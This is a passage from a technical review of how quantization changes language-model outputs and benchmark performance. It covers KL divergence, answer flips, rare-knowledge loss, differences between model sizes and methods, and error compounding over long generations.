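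Averaging matters most when measuring the loss of small details. Suppose one exception in a prompt decides the answer. The original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the quantized model reverses them. KL at that position is 1.76, but if the other 999 positions in the test have a KL of 0.01 each, the average rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0118. A quantized model could therefore fail every prompt of this kind and still have a low average KL.

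### Flips and correctness agreement

On a test with right answers, the tester can compare the two models item by item. Flips are the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, in either direction. Correctness agreement, which Rababah and colleagues introduced, is the share of items that both get right. If A₀ and A_q are the two models' accuracies and CA is correctness agreement, then

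flips = A₀ + A_q − 2 × CA

Neither quantity can be determined from accuracy alone. Two models that both score 60 percent can have a correctness agreement anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, with flips falling from 80 percent to zero as agreement rises.

Dutta and colleagues introduced the idea of counting flips in quantized language models. They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tasks, using mostly Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights had a negligible number of flips. Flips and KL ranked the quantized models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981.

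Nearly as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong, mostly because the model's wrong answers have smaller margins. When Llama 2 70B answered an MMLU question correctly, its first choice led the second by 0.758 on average, compared with 0.434 when it answered wrongly. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2 percent of them but only 5.0 percent of the right ones. At these rates, a model that got 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If 40 percent of those 53 became correct, it would gain 21 right answers, so accuracy would fall by less than a point even though 51 answers had switched between right and wrong. McNemar's test, a significance test for paired results, is used to check whether an imbalance such as 30 losses against 21 gains could be due to chance.

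The flip count omits answers that change from one wrong option to another. Including them would have raised Dutta and colleagues' MMLU figures by 43 percent.

Dutta and colleagues also tested free-form writing on 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.02 in its three 4-bit versions. When they read the answers, they found that one 4-bit version ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence, and included books from 1954 in a list meant only for books published after 1980. In both cases, the model failed to apply a specific detail of the prompt. But they chose ten examples from about thirty with similar problems, and the 16-bit model also missed an instruction about capital letters, so the examples don't show how much more often such errors happen at 4 bits.

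Rababah and colleagues followed correctness agreement down from 8 bits to 2 on four models. These are their results on ARC, a set of school science questions, as percentages:

| Model | Q8_0 | Q4_K | Q3_K | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.3 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 50.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 51.0 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 47.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 59.3 |

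Agreement with the original model barely changes down to 4 bits and falls at 2 bits, where the query and key matrices were also among the most distorted. The absolute figures are much less trustworthy than this trend. Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.1 percent on ARC at full precision and 64.2 percent at Q8_0, a drop far too large for 8-bit rounding to explain, and Vicuna gained 10 points at Q8_0. On Winogrande, which has two options per question, the 8-bit copies agreed with the originals little more often than chance, although nearly identical weights should produce nearly identical guesses even on questions the model cannot answer. The originals probably went through a different scoring set-up, so the quantized versions in each row can be compared with each other but not with the original.

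Rababah and colleagues also misread their best score, a correctness agreement of 68.2 percent for Mistral 7B at Q6_K. They take it to imply that 31.8 percent of decisions flipped, but that remainder includes questions both models got wrong. The formula above gives 80.8 + 71.0 − 136.4 = 15.4 percent, though this figure still depends on the doubtful baseline.

### Which answers change

If small margins make answers easier to change, quantization should mostly change answers the original model was unsure of. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, using 13 sets of questions about social bias and ten models in five quantized versions each. They measured uncertainty on a scale from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when all options are equally likely. Answers with uncertainty above 0.66 changed 10 to 20 percent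 of the time after quantization, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2 percent of the time on most of the question sets. More answers changed when the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them. This suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes, although the extra training may have altered other things too.

Hua and colleagues found that up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased after quantization, even though the overall bias score did not change significantly. The 21 percent figure comes from open-ended conversations labeled by a classifier, and it is best treated as an upper limit because the classifier raised many false alarms on two other open-ended sets. On two sets with fixed answer options, which need no classifier, 13 to 14 percent of responses switched. Rounding to 8 bits significantly shifted about 2 percent of the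 bias scores, while the 4-bit methods shifted 9 to 13 percent.

Small models change much more. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion weights, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions after plain rounding with no calibration data. They counted every changed answer, including changes from one wrong option to another. Going from 16 bits to 8 changed 5.0 percent of the answers but lowered accuracy only from 49.6 to 49.5 percent. Khan and T compared the lower precisions with the 8-bit copy, so that 5 percent is the noise floor for those comparisons.

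| Bits per weight in the rounded layers | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy's |
|---|---|---|
| 8.25 | 49.5% | – |
| 6.25 | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 5.25 | 47.3% | 32.4% |
| 4.25 | 36.8% | 50.6% |
| 3.25 | 24.6% | 74.3% |

At 6.25 bits, nearly one answer in six differs from the reference, and accuracy is slightly higher. At 3.25 bits the model is guessing, since random picks among four options would differ from the reference 75 percent of the time. These rates are a poor estimate for a 27-billion-weight model with a carefully made 4-bit file. The test model gets half the questions wrong even at 16 bits, so many of its answers win by small margins, and the study used plain rounding, the crudest method available. The larger Qwen3-1.7B changed only 9.8 percent of its answers at 6.25 bits, but Hua and colleagues found no steady benefit from size between 0.5 and 14 billion weights.

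In the same experiment, the rule that rounding disturbs mainly uncertain answers held at 6.25 bits but not at 3.25 bits. At 6.25 bits, the rounded copy's probabilities tended to be further from the 8-bit copy's on questions where the 8-bit copy was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.41. At 3.25 bits the correlation was −0.41. A nearly random copy differs most from the 8-bit copy where the 8-bit copy was confident, so confidence does not protect an answer when rounding damages the model severely.

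### One token or thirty-two

Testers usually measure top-1 agreement by feeding both models the same text and comparing their next-token choices at every position. A disagreement at one position doesn't change the text either model receives at the next. In real use, each token a model writes affects everything it writes afterward. Even if two models agree on 99 percent of tokens, they would produce identical 32-token outputs only 72 percent of the time and identical 500-token outputs less than 1 percent of the time, assuming disagreements are independent.

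Unsloth built a test for this problem, using the 300 held-out prompts described earlier. Each version of Qwen3.8 27B continued the prompts for 32 tokens, always taking its most likely token, and Unsloth compared the results with the BF16 model's. A 1-bit file with about 77 percent top-1 agreement scored about 8 percent on the 32-token test. UD-Q2_K_XL, at about 3 bits per weight, scored about 25 percent. It is unclear from Unsloth's description whether the score is the share of prompts on which all 32 tokens match or the share of matching positions across all prompts. If it counts whole matches, 8 percent is higher than would be expected if errors were independent, because 0.77 to the 32nd power is about 0.02 percent. Disagreements would then have to be concentrated in some of the prompts, as they would be if rounding changed the model's choices in uncertain passages but not in predictable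 ones.

Unsloth is testing its own files, so its rankings need independent checking. The 8 percent figure is more credible because it counts against Unsloth's product, and Unsloth cites it when warning users not to run the 1-bit files as agents.

The test is so strict that it can also mislead. If the original model begins a reply with "Certainly" and the quantized model begins with "Sure", the rest of the two replies may not match either, even when both are correct. A score of 25 percent therefore does not mean that three answers in four are bad.

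### Does a greater distance mean lower quality?

Across a wide range of damage, benchmark accuracy generally falls as the quantized model's KL divergence from the original rises. Helcig and colleagues found that the decline is roughly linear for models close to the original. *QUASAR* (2026) reports that lower KL went with higher average accuracy on eight benchmarks, for two models at 4, 3 and 2 bits.

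Distance from the original model is a poor guide to small differences in task performance. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates how often a quantized model disagrees with the original from whether the disagreements help or hurt. In mildly quantized versions of a Qwen model, KL correlated closely with the number of disagreements (0.94), but it was only weakly related to whether they helped or hurt, which varied by task. The link between KL and lower scores came mainly from badly degraded versions. For a second model, Devstral, KL's correlation with the number of disagreements was only 0.55. Felicio reports a sharper contrast from pruning, in which two methods moved Gemma 3 4B equally far from the original on school mathematics, with a KL of 0.10 and nearly the same share of changed tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

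How much distance matters also depends on what the user needs. With random sampling, an unquantized model's own benchmark scores vary by about 1 percent from run to run. Using a method that gives each layer its own number of bits, Helcig and colleagues kept scores within that variation at averages as low as 3.3 bits per weight, depending on the model. Keeping the expected acceptance rate at 0.99 took 5 to 6 bits. Between those two levels, benchmark scores show no loss, but the model's probabilities have measurably shifted. If fine-detail tasks do suffer before others, standard benchmarks could miss some of the loss in that range, because few of their questions depend on one easily overlooked detail.

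A small distance from the original model is better evidence about lost quality than a large one. If the quantized model's outputs match the original's on the prompts a user cares about, it cannot have lost much on those prompts. It may have lost a lot or nothing when the outputs differ, and a test with known correct answers is needed to find out which.

### Can readers or models tell the difference?

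People slightly prefer the original model's answers to those of a heavily quantized version. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), human judges compared answers from a 103-billion-weight model with answers from its quantized versions in French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. On average across the four languages, they preferred the 4-bit answers about 45 percent of the time on a harder set of prompts and 48 percent on an easier one, where 50 percent would mean no preference. For the 8-bit answers, the figures were 49 and 51 percent.

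In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested whether a model can tell which version of itself wrote an answer. They showed each of four 16-bit models answers from its 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions and trained a simple classifier on the 16-bit model's internal activations to identify the source. The classifier was right just under 40 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. After further training, the 16-bit model picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85 percent of the time when shown all three versions' answers to the same question, but its accuracy on a single text rose only to about 38 percent. The comparison was somewhat easier than real use because Izawa and colleagues had removed questions on which all three versions gave identical answers.

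Someone who reads one answer at a time from a 4-bit model has a harder task because they have no other answer to compare it with. Asking the model does not help, because the quantized models could not reliably report their own precision, even when shown their own earlier answers. A classifier on their internal activations, however, identified the precision almost perfectly just after the first rounded layer. Training let models report that signal, but not for quantization methods they had not seen in training. A component built for the same purpose in *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) gave uneven results across kinds of hardware.

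## Which abilities fall first as bits are removed

As the number of bits falls, a model loses accuracy on factual and reasoning questions before it loses accuracy on common-sense questions. The gap is widest at about 3 bits per weight. At 4 bits, most models lose too little accuracy to show which abilities fall first. When ordinary methods round nearly every weight to 2 bits, models fail at all three kinds of question.

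### Common sense, knowledge and reasoning

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tests 76 quantized versions of ten models from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3) on 11 benchmarks with short final answers. It applies GPTQ to all ten models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, and plain rounding, AWQ and SpQR to six of them at 4 and 3 bits. SpQR keeps in high precision the few weights that would otherwise cause the largest errors.

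Their measure, retention, is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives quantization:

retention = 100 × (quantized accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Suppose the original model scores 70 percent on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25 percent. A retention of 80 means the quantized model keeps 80 percent of that 45-point margin over guessing, so it scores 25 + 0.8 × 45 = 61 percent.

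| Model and method | 4 bits, overall | 3 bits, overall | 3 bits, common sense | 3 bits, knowledge | 3 bits, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain rounding | 91.6 | 39.3 | 60.2 | 33.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GPTQ | 93.6 | 67.5 | 84.7 | 57.9 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, AWQ | 90.3 | 73.4 | 84.9 | 71.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SpQR | 98.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, plain rounding | 96.9 | 64.0 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 54.7 |
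| Qwen3 14B, GPTQ | 98.1 | 90.8 | 95.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, AWQ | 96.1 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, SpQR | 98.7 | 94.5 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 93.9 |

At 3 bits, common sense had the highest retention in all 25 combinations of model and method. Reasoning had the lowest in 15 and knowledge in the other 10, so neither reliably falls first. Zhou and colleagues link the differences between tasks to how strongly the rounding errors align with each task's activations.

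The choice of method mattered as much as the kind of task. The median drop in retention from 4 bits to 3 was 43.7 points for plain rounding, 12.7 for GPTQ, 10.8 for AWQ and 5.9 for SpQR. AWQ's figure makes it look slightly better than it was, because it had often already lost more by 4 bits. On Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ fell only 2.8 points from 86.7, while GPTQ fell from 96.5 to almost the same level at 3 bits.

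The common-sense, knowledge and reasoning benchmarks also differ in format and difficulty. All five common-sense benchmarks are multiple-choice, while the knowledge and reasoning groups each include a test on which the model has to write out the answer. ARC-Easy counts as common sense and ARC-Challenge as reasoning, although both consist of school science questions and differ mainly in difficulty. Easy questions tend to have wide margins, so rounding errors are less likely to change the answers. Part of the reason common-sense scores drop less may therefore be that the questions are easy and multiple-choice.

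The labels also shift from study to study. In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025), Zhou, Cao and colleagues put MMLU under "application", whereas the 2026 study counts it as knowledge. The earlier study fitted one formula to 293 configurations of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, nearly all of them made with GPTQ at 3 or 4 bits:

−ln(accuracy above chance) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

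Here N is the number of weights, B the number of bits, C the amount of calibration data and G the number of weights that share a scale. Accuracy above chance runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. When the researchers fitted each kind of task separately, accuracy depended most on precision for reasoning, on model size for application and on calibration data for memorization.

The overall fit gave β = −1.067, so going from 4 bits to 3 raises the left side of the formula by about 28 percent. This would lower an above-chance accuracy of 0.60 to about 0.52. The quantization settings have effects of similar size. In the formula for 3-bit models, shrinking the groups from 1,024 weights to 32 lowers the left side by a third, and enlarging the calibration set from 8 samples to 1,024 lowers it by about 12 percent. A 3-bit model's failures at reasoning may therefore be due as much to large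 groups as to the bit-width.

### Rare facts and rare words

Some facts are lost before others. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested 55 quantized files of Qwen3.6 27B on 1,400 trivia questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier includes the name of the strait between Sicily and mainland Italy, and the full-precision model answered 99.5 percent of it correctly. It got 38 percent in the fourth tier, 10 percent in the fifth and 3 to 4 percent in the last two. Files above 20 GB, which use 5 bits or more, did as well as the full-precision model. Accuracy was lower in the 3-bit files and lower still in the 2-bit ones, and the most obscure facts were lost first. The evidence for that order must come mostly from the middle tiers, because the full-precision model answered few questions correctly in the last two.

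Migdał found that, across models, accuracy on these questions rises about 16 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. The 4-bit files of Qwen3.6 27B scored well above the trend for models of the same file size. At 4 bits, quantizing a larger model therefore fits more facts into a given amount of memory than choosing a smaller one. Migdał suggests that this advantage shrinks at lower precision because training adapts a smaller model to the data, whereas post-training quantization is only meant to keep a model close to the original.

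Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, separated knowing a word from being able to write it. They tested 27 models, ranging from 0.35 to 14 billion weights, on 429 rare English words. One prompt asked for three sentences that included a given word, and another asked for a one-sentence definition. They scored the definitions against lists of synonyms, and two language models and a human reviewer checked the scoring.

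At Q2_K, the smallest of the common llama.cpp formats, the 1-billion-weight Granite 4.0 still included the supplied word almost as often as before, but it defined 43.6 percent fewer words correctly. It defined "dirge" correctly at full precision, but at Q2_K it suggested that the word was a misspelling, and when prompted to include the word, it wrote of taking "a dirge through Europe". Across the models below 2 billion weights, the number of correct definitions fell by 20 to 67 percent. These losses were measured at Q2_K, except for the smallest model, which has no Q2_K file and lost 47 percent at 3 bits.

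Defining a word is harder than including it, so the researchers also tested 100 common words. Quantization hurt definitions of rare words more than definitions of common words in all eight models below 2 billion weights, and the difference was significant in six. Frequency also mattered among the rare words. Of those Granite could define at full precision, it could no longer define 57 percent of the rarest third and 37 percent of the least rare third after quantization.

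Larger models were damaged much less. No model above 2 billion weights lost more than 14.1 percent of its definitions at Q2_K, except for three files that stopped working and one badly damaged 3.8-billion-weight model. Q4_K_M caused no significant loss in any model of 1 billion weights or more. Perplexity rose by similar amounts in models with very different losses. It rose by 44.7 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, which lost 3.6 percent of its definitions, and by 47.6 percent for the Granite model, which lost 43.6 percent.

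The inclusion task required the model to use one specific word from its prompt, and most of the small models could still do that after they had lost much of what they knew about the word. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that models lose the ability to read the prompt before they lose stored knowledge. The word was the focus of a short prompt and hard to overlook, and Singh and colleagues did not score whether the model obeyed the prompt's other instructions, such as writing exactly three sentences.

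The rule that rare things are lost first also has a counterexample. Singh and colleagues cite Wu and others (2026), who found that three models of 8 to 9 billion weights lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular people and places than on questions about obscure ones. Wu's team measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and used eleven compression methods, so the results are not directly comparable. For now, the rule is best supported for word meanings in very small models and for trivia in one 27-billion-weight model.

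### Code, reading and mathematics

Davidsson and Nugues (2026), in *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, tested eight models on three kinds of task. MMLU-Pro has knowledge and reasoning questions with ten options. CRUXEval checks whether a model can follow what a short Python function does. MuSR asks a multiple-choice question about a story of roughly 1,000 words, such as a murder mystery. They used each model's 8-bit file as the baseline, so the figures leave out any loss between 16 and 8 bits.

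| Model | MMLU-Pro, Q8_0 → Q2_K | CRUXEval, Q8_0 → Q2_K | MuSR, Q8_0 → Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3 → 38.8 | 55.4 → 46.2 | 43.5 → 41.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 49.9 → 42.9 | 54.2 → 43.3 | 44.8 → 42.5 |
| Phi-3 medium 14B | 47.1 → 3.2 | 26.7 → 0.6 | 25.8 → 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.0 → 39.5 | 37.3 → 38.0 | 43.2 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 → 17.8 | 31.6 → 25.7 | 37.1 → 40.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.4 → 24.1 | 12.5 → 19.6 | 41.1 → 40.6 |
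| Phi-3 mini 4B | 27.5 → 6.1 | 6.6 → 0.4 | 7.7 → 7.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 14.8 → 11.9 | 25.2 → 22.7 | 40.6 → 37.5 |

Outside the Phi-3 family, MMLU-Pro scores fell for every model, CRUXEval scores fell for four of six, and MuSR scores barely changed. Davidsson and Nugues conclude that quantization harms knowledge and complex reasoning more than understanding of code or text.

MuSR is the test here that most resembles finding a detail in a passage. Its stable scores are weak evidence that quantization preserves attention to detail, because the test hardly distinguishes between these models. Gemma 2B scored 40.6 percent at 8 bits and Llama 3 70B scored 43.5, although the two are far apart on the other tests. With so small a gap between a weak model and a strong one, MuSR cannot show much loss. The CRUXEval results are noisy. Mistral's score rose by more than half as its precision fell, and rounding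 is unlikely to have improved its ability to read code.

DeepSeek's large models show a clearer order. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, tested several files of the 671-billion-weight models V3 and R1. For V3, some of the scores were:

| Benchmark | 8-bit original | 4.82 bits | 3.81 bits | 2.91 bits | Retention at 2.91 bits |
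|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 38.3 | 41.7 | 38.7 | 15.4 | 40 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.2 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 43.7 | 68 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 29.1 | 80 |
| MATH 500 (mathematics) | 89.9 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 86 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 94 |

The last column applies Zhou and colleagues' retention formula to these scores. V3 lost almost nothing on any benchmark down to 3.81 bits. At 2.91 bits, it lost the most on the hardest mathematics and the least on multiple-choice knowledge. AIME has only 30 questions, but V3's 23-point loss on it is far larger than the spread of 3 to 5 points that Zhao's team reports for repeated runs.

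A 2.70-bit R1 file lost only 0.94 percent of its average score, while a 2.91-bit V3 file lost 8.91 percent. The R1 file came from Unsloth, which gives sensitive tensors more bits, and the V3 file was a standard llama.cpp one. R1 also reasons at length before answering, and V3 does not. Because the team did not test both kinds of 2-bit file on one model, either difference could explain the gap. The baselines came from hosted services rather than the engine that ran the quantized files, which makes differences of a point or so unreliable.

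The 3-bit results are better evidence that the allocation of bits matters. Zhao and colleagues built a mixed file that gave 4 or 6 bits to selected tensors, including the feed-forward "down" matrices in some layers. The file averaged 3.59 bits per weight, yet its average score was higher than that of the standard 3.81-bit file for both models, though the gain for V3 was less than a point.

### Qwen3.8 27B and instruction following

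Migdał's study tested one current model, Qwen3.8 27B, on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test; IFBench, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions; and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Migdał first reproduced the scores that Qwen had published for the full model, then tested smaller quantized files. GPQA Diamond and IFBench ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and Terminal-Bench ran only at the highest, with a three-hour limit per task. Renting the graphics cards cost about $3,000.

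| File | Size | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 55 GB | matches Qwen's figure | matches Qwen's figure | matches Qwen's figure |
| Q8_0 | 29 GB | little change | no change | not run |
| Q4_K_M | 17 GB | little change | no change | matches BF16 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 10.7 GB | slightly lower | no change | noticeably lower |
| UD-IQ1_S | 6.2 GB | around chance | useless | useless |

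Even after its drop, the 10.7 GB file scored on par with the Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks that both it and the original solved, it took as many turns but wrote about a quarter more tokens. At 6.2 GB, longer reasoning made the science answers worse.

The charts show 95 percent Wilson intervals, which express the uncertainty of a score on a limited number of questions. For one pass through GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a score of 90 percent has an interval of about 85 to 93 percent. For Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, a score of 70 percent has an interval of about 60 to 79 percent. These intervals treat the questions as a random sample, so they overstate how much a score would vary if the same model were run on the same test again. Even so, equal scores on Terminal-Bench do not rule out a loss of several points at 4 bits. Counting the tasks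 that each version solved and the other did not would narrow the range.

Nobody can repeat most of these tests on identical files because Unsloth replaced its 2-, 4- and 8-bit files on 19 August 2026, a week before Migdał published. The 1-bit results come from Unsloth's newer method, so an outdated method does not explain the collapse.

The IFBench result surprised Migdał, and it is the most relevant to details in prompts. At about 3 bits per weight, the ability to follow explicit instructions had not declined, although science and programming had already begun to. Another test points the same way at 4 bits. The builder of FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B bnb 4bit*, an NF4 version, ran it on IFEval and found no net change from the original. Each version succeeded on 28 prompts that the other failed. The uncertainty was 2.7 points either way, so a small loss is still possible. Scores for individual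 instruction types changed by −14.8 to +8.3 points, but with only 12 to 52 prompts per type, the builder treats these changes as noise. Damage to one narrow kind of instruction could go unnoticed in a test of this size.

### Model size and length of training

Larger models usually lose less at the same precision. Zhou and colleagues rounded five sizes of Qwen3 with GPTQ. Their retention on nine of the 11 benchmarks was:

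| Weights | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits, common sense | 3 bits, knowledge | 3 bits, reasoning | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.8 | 30.6 | 55.3 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7 | 44.2 | 70.2 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 billion | 95.4 | 72.4 | 85.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 95.9 | 81.2 | 89.5 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 98.1 | 87.9 | 93.7 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 8.4 |

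Model size helps most with knowledge and reasoning at 3 bits and does not help at 2 bits. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern for rare words. The number of weights in a model predicted how well its definitions held up (a rank correlation of 0.72), but vocabulary size did not (0.12). In five of six families, the largest model lost less than the smallest.

A larger model can lose more than a smaller one from a different family. At Q2_K, Llama 3 70B lost 30 percent of its MMLU-Pro score, while Gemma 2 9B lost 12 percent. Losses can also differ between builds of the same model. Singh's team tested two Q2_K files of Llama 3.2 1B from different publishers, and one lost 61.1 percent of its definitions while the other lost 43.6 percent.

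Researchers disagree about whether long training makes models more fragile. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, quantized more than 1,500 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Most of the analysis used the Pythia models, which run from 160 million to 12 billion weights, after up to 206 billion tokens of training. They measured how much rounding raised the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and fitted this formula:

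rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

Doubling the training text increases the damage from quantization by 44 percent, while doubling the model's size reduces it by about 14 percent. A model would have to be five times as large to offset twice as much training. The proposed explanation is that weights change a lot early in training, so the model must tolerate disturbance, but later the changes become tiny and the model comes to depend on digits that rounding removes. Models trained on 100 trillion tokens are predicted to suffer severe damage at 2 and 3 bits.

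Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, agree that the damage from rounding grows during training, but they attribute it to the falling learning rate rather than the amount of text seen. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. Most training programs lower it toward the end, so a model that has seen more text has usually also reached a lower learning rate. SmolLM3's developers, however, held the 3-billion-weight model's learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. After an early rise, the damage stayed fairly level through the constant phase, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

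They then trained their own small models and lowered the learning rate at different points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. Quantization did similar damage to the 160-million-weight models however much text they had trained on. The damage did grow with more training under the gradually falling learning rate used in earlier work.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues explain the Pythia results better, because the later checkpoints had both seen more text and reached a lower learning rate, so their effects could not be separated. But their controlled experiments stop at 100 billion tokens, and their evidence from larger models comes from other teams' training runs, in which several things changed at once. Their smallest models, with 70 million weights, still lost somewhat more when quantized after longer training. They did not challenge the benefit of model size in Ouyang's formula.

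The number of tokens a model was trained on is therefore a poor guide to how well it will tolerate rounding. Later training stages also matter. In SmolLM3, training on longer contexts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, and a later stage that taught general reasoning increased it. The final model, made by averaging the weights from two stages, was damaged less than the model from either stage.

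### A cliff or a slope

Results at 4 bits mostly agree. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2025) ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* and found that models with 4-bit weights were competitive with those using 8-bit weights and activations. The 8-bit models lost 1 to 3 percent in accuracy when well tuned. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models of 7 to 14 billion weights retained 87 to 99 percent of their above-chance accuracy at 4 bits. The exceptions are very small models, such as the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3, which retained 71 percent.

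Migdał describes a cliff below 4 bits, with no measurable change at first, then a small decline and finally a collapse. A smooth curve can look like this. Ouyang's formula has no break in it, but it depends on the number of bits raised to the power 5.5. For a 12-billion-weight model trained on 206 billion tokens, it predicts that loss rises by about 0.04 at 4 bits, 0.19 at 3 bits and 1.7 at 2 bits. This raises perplexity by 4 percent at 4 bits and 21 percent at 3 bits, and multiplies it by more than five at 2 bits.

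Benchmark scores make the curve even less straight, because small errors rarely change the model's answer and a score cannot fall much further once the model is guessing. In the trivia study, the curve's shape depended heavily on the horizontal axis. Accuracy stayed flat and then dropped steeply as file size shrank, but it fell in almost a straight line as KL divergence from the original model increased (a correlation of −0.981).

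Some files fail abruptly. Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 lost at most 4 percent of the rare-word definitions at 3 bits but over 97 percent at Q2_K. The Q2_K file of Qwen2.5 3B produced strings of digits and had a perplexity of 21,797, compared with 9.04 at full precision. Other models of about 3 billion weights still worked at Q2_K. Phi-3 mini and the larger Phi-3 medium also collapsed at Q2_K in Davidsson and Nugues' tests, so the Phi-3 family may be unusually fragile, although Singh and colleagues could not determine whether such failures came from a fragile model or a faulty conversion.

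Much of the apparent disagreement about 2 bits comes from labels. Zhou's 2-bit GPTQ models store the rounded weights in 2 bits, and they collapsed. Files labeled Q2_K usually average about 3 bits, where most models still work. The small files of Qwen3.8 27B show the same thing:

| File | Size | Average bits per weight | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-IQ3_S | 13.8 GB | 4.0 | 92.4% top-1 agreement with the original |
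| UD-Q2_K_XL | 10.7 GB | 3.1 | small losses on two of Migdał's three tests |
| Escha-W2 | 10.15 GB | 3.0 | one GPQA Diamond question behind an 8-bit version |
| UD-IQ1_S | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | around chance on GPQA Diamond |

The AD-IQ3_S figure comes from Atomic Chat, which publishes quantized files and reports that every version of this model degrades quickly below 10 GB. The Escha-W2 figure comes from its makers' Hugging Face page, *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2*, which lists 2.47 bits per weight for the rounded matrices. The whole file averages about 3 bits because the embedding and output matrices stay at 8. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ* page reports that a 3-bit version scored 91.41 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 89.90 for the original. The difference is three questions in a single run, and the version's makers warn against treating the result as a definitive estimate.

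For this model, the steep part of the curve lies between about 3 and 2 bits per weight, but it can lie elsewhere for other models of that size. Hugging Face's *Bonsai 27B gguf* page describes a 1-bit model built on the closely related Qwen3.6 27B, which averages 1.125 bits per weight and takes up 3.9 GB. The page reports an average of 76.11 over 15 benchmarks, or 89.5 percent of the full-precision score. That percentage is a ratio of raw scores, which include points a model could get by guessing, so it gives a higher figure than Zhou's retention would. Even so, the model does far better than Unsloth's larger 1.8-bit file, whose answers are near chance.

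## Long answers and agent work

A language model reads back every token it writes, so one token changed by rounding can alter the rest of the answer. Multiple-choice tests barely show this effect because the answer takes only a token or two. The effect matters far more for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and for agents, which are models that call programs (tools), read the results and decide what to do next.

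### One changed token

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that once rounding has changed a token, both the rounding error and the altered text disturb the next prediction. *Mix-Quant* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that long agent runs increase the risk. To reduce that risk, the paper proposes reading the prompt in a 4-bit format and writing the answer at high precision.

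If we again assume that the disagreements are independent, the chance that the two outputs still match after n steps is 0.99ⁿ at 99 percent agreement and 0.97ⁿ at 97 percent agreement.

| Steps | 99% agreement per step | 97% agreement per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 30 | 74% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |
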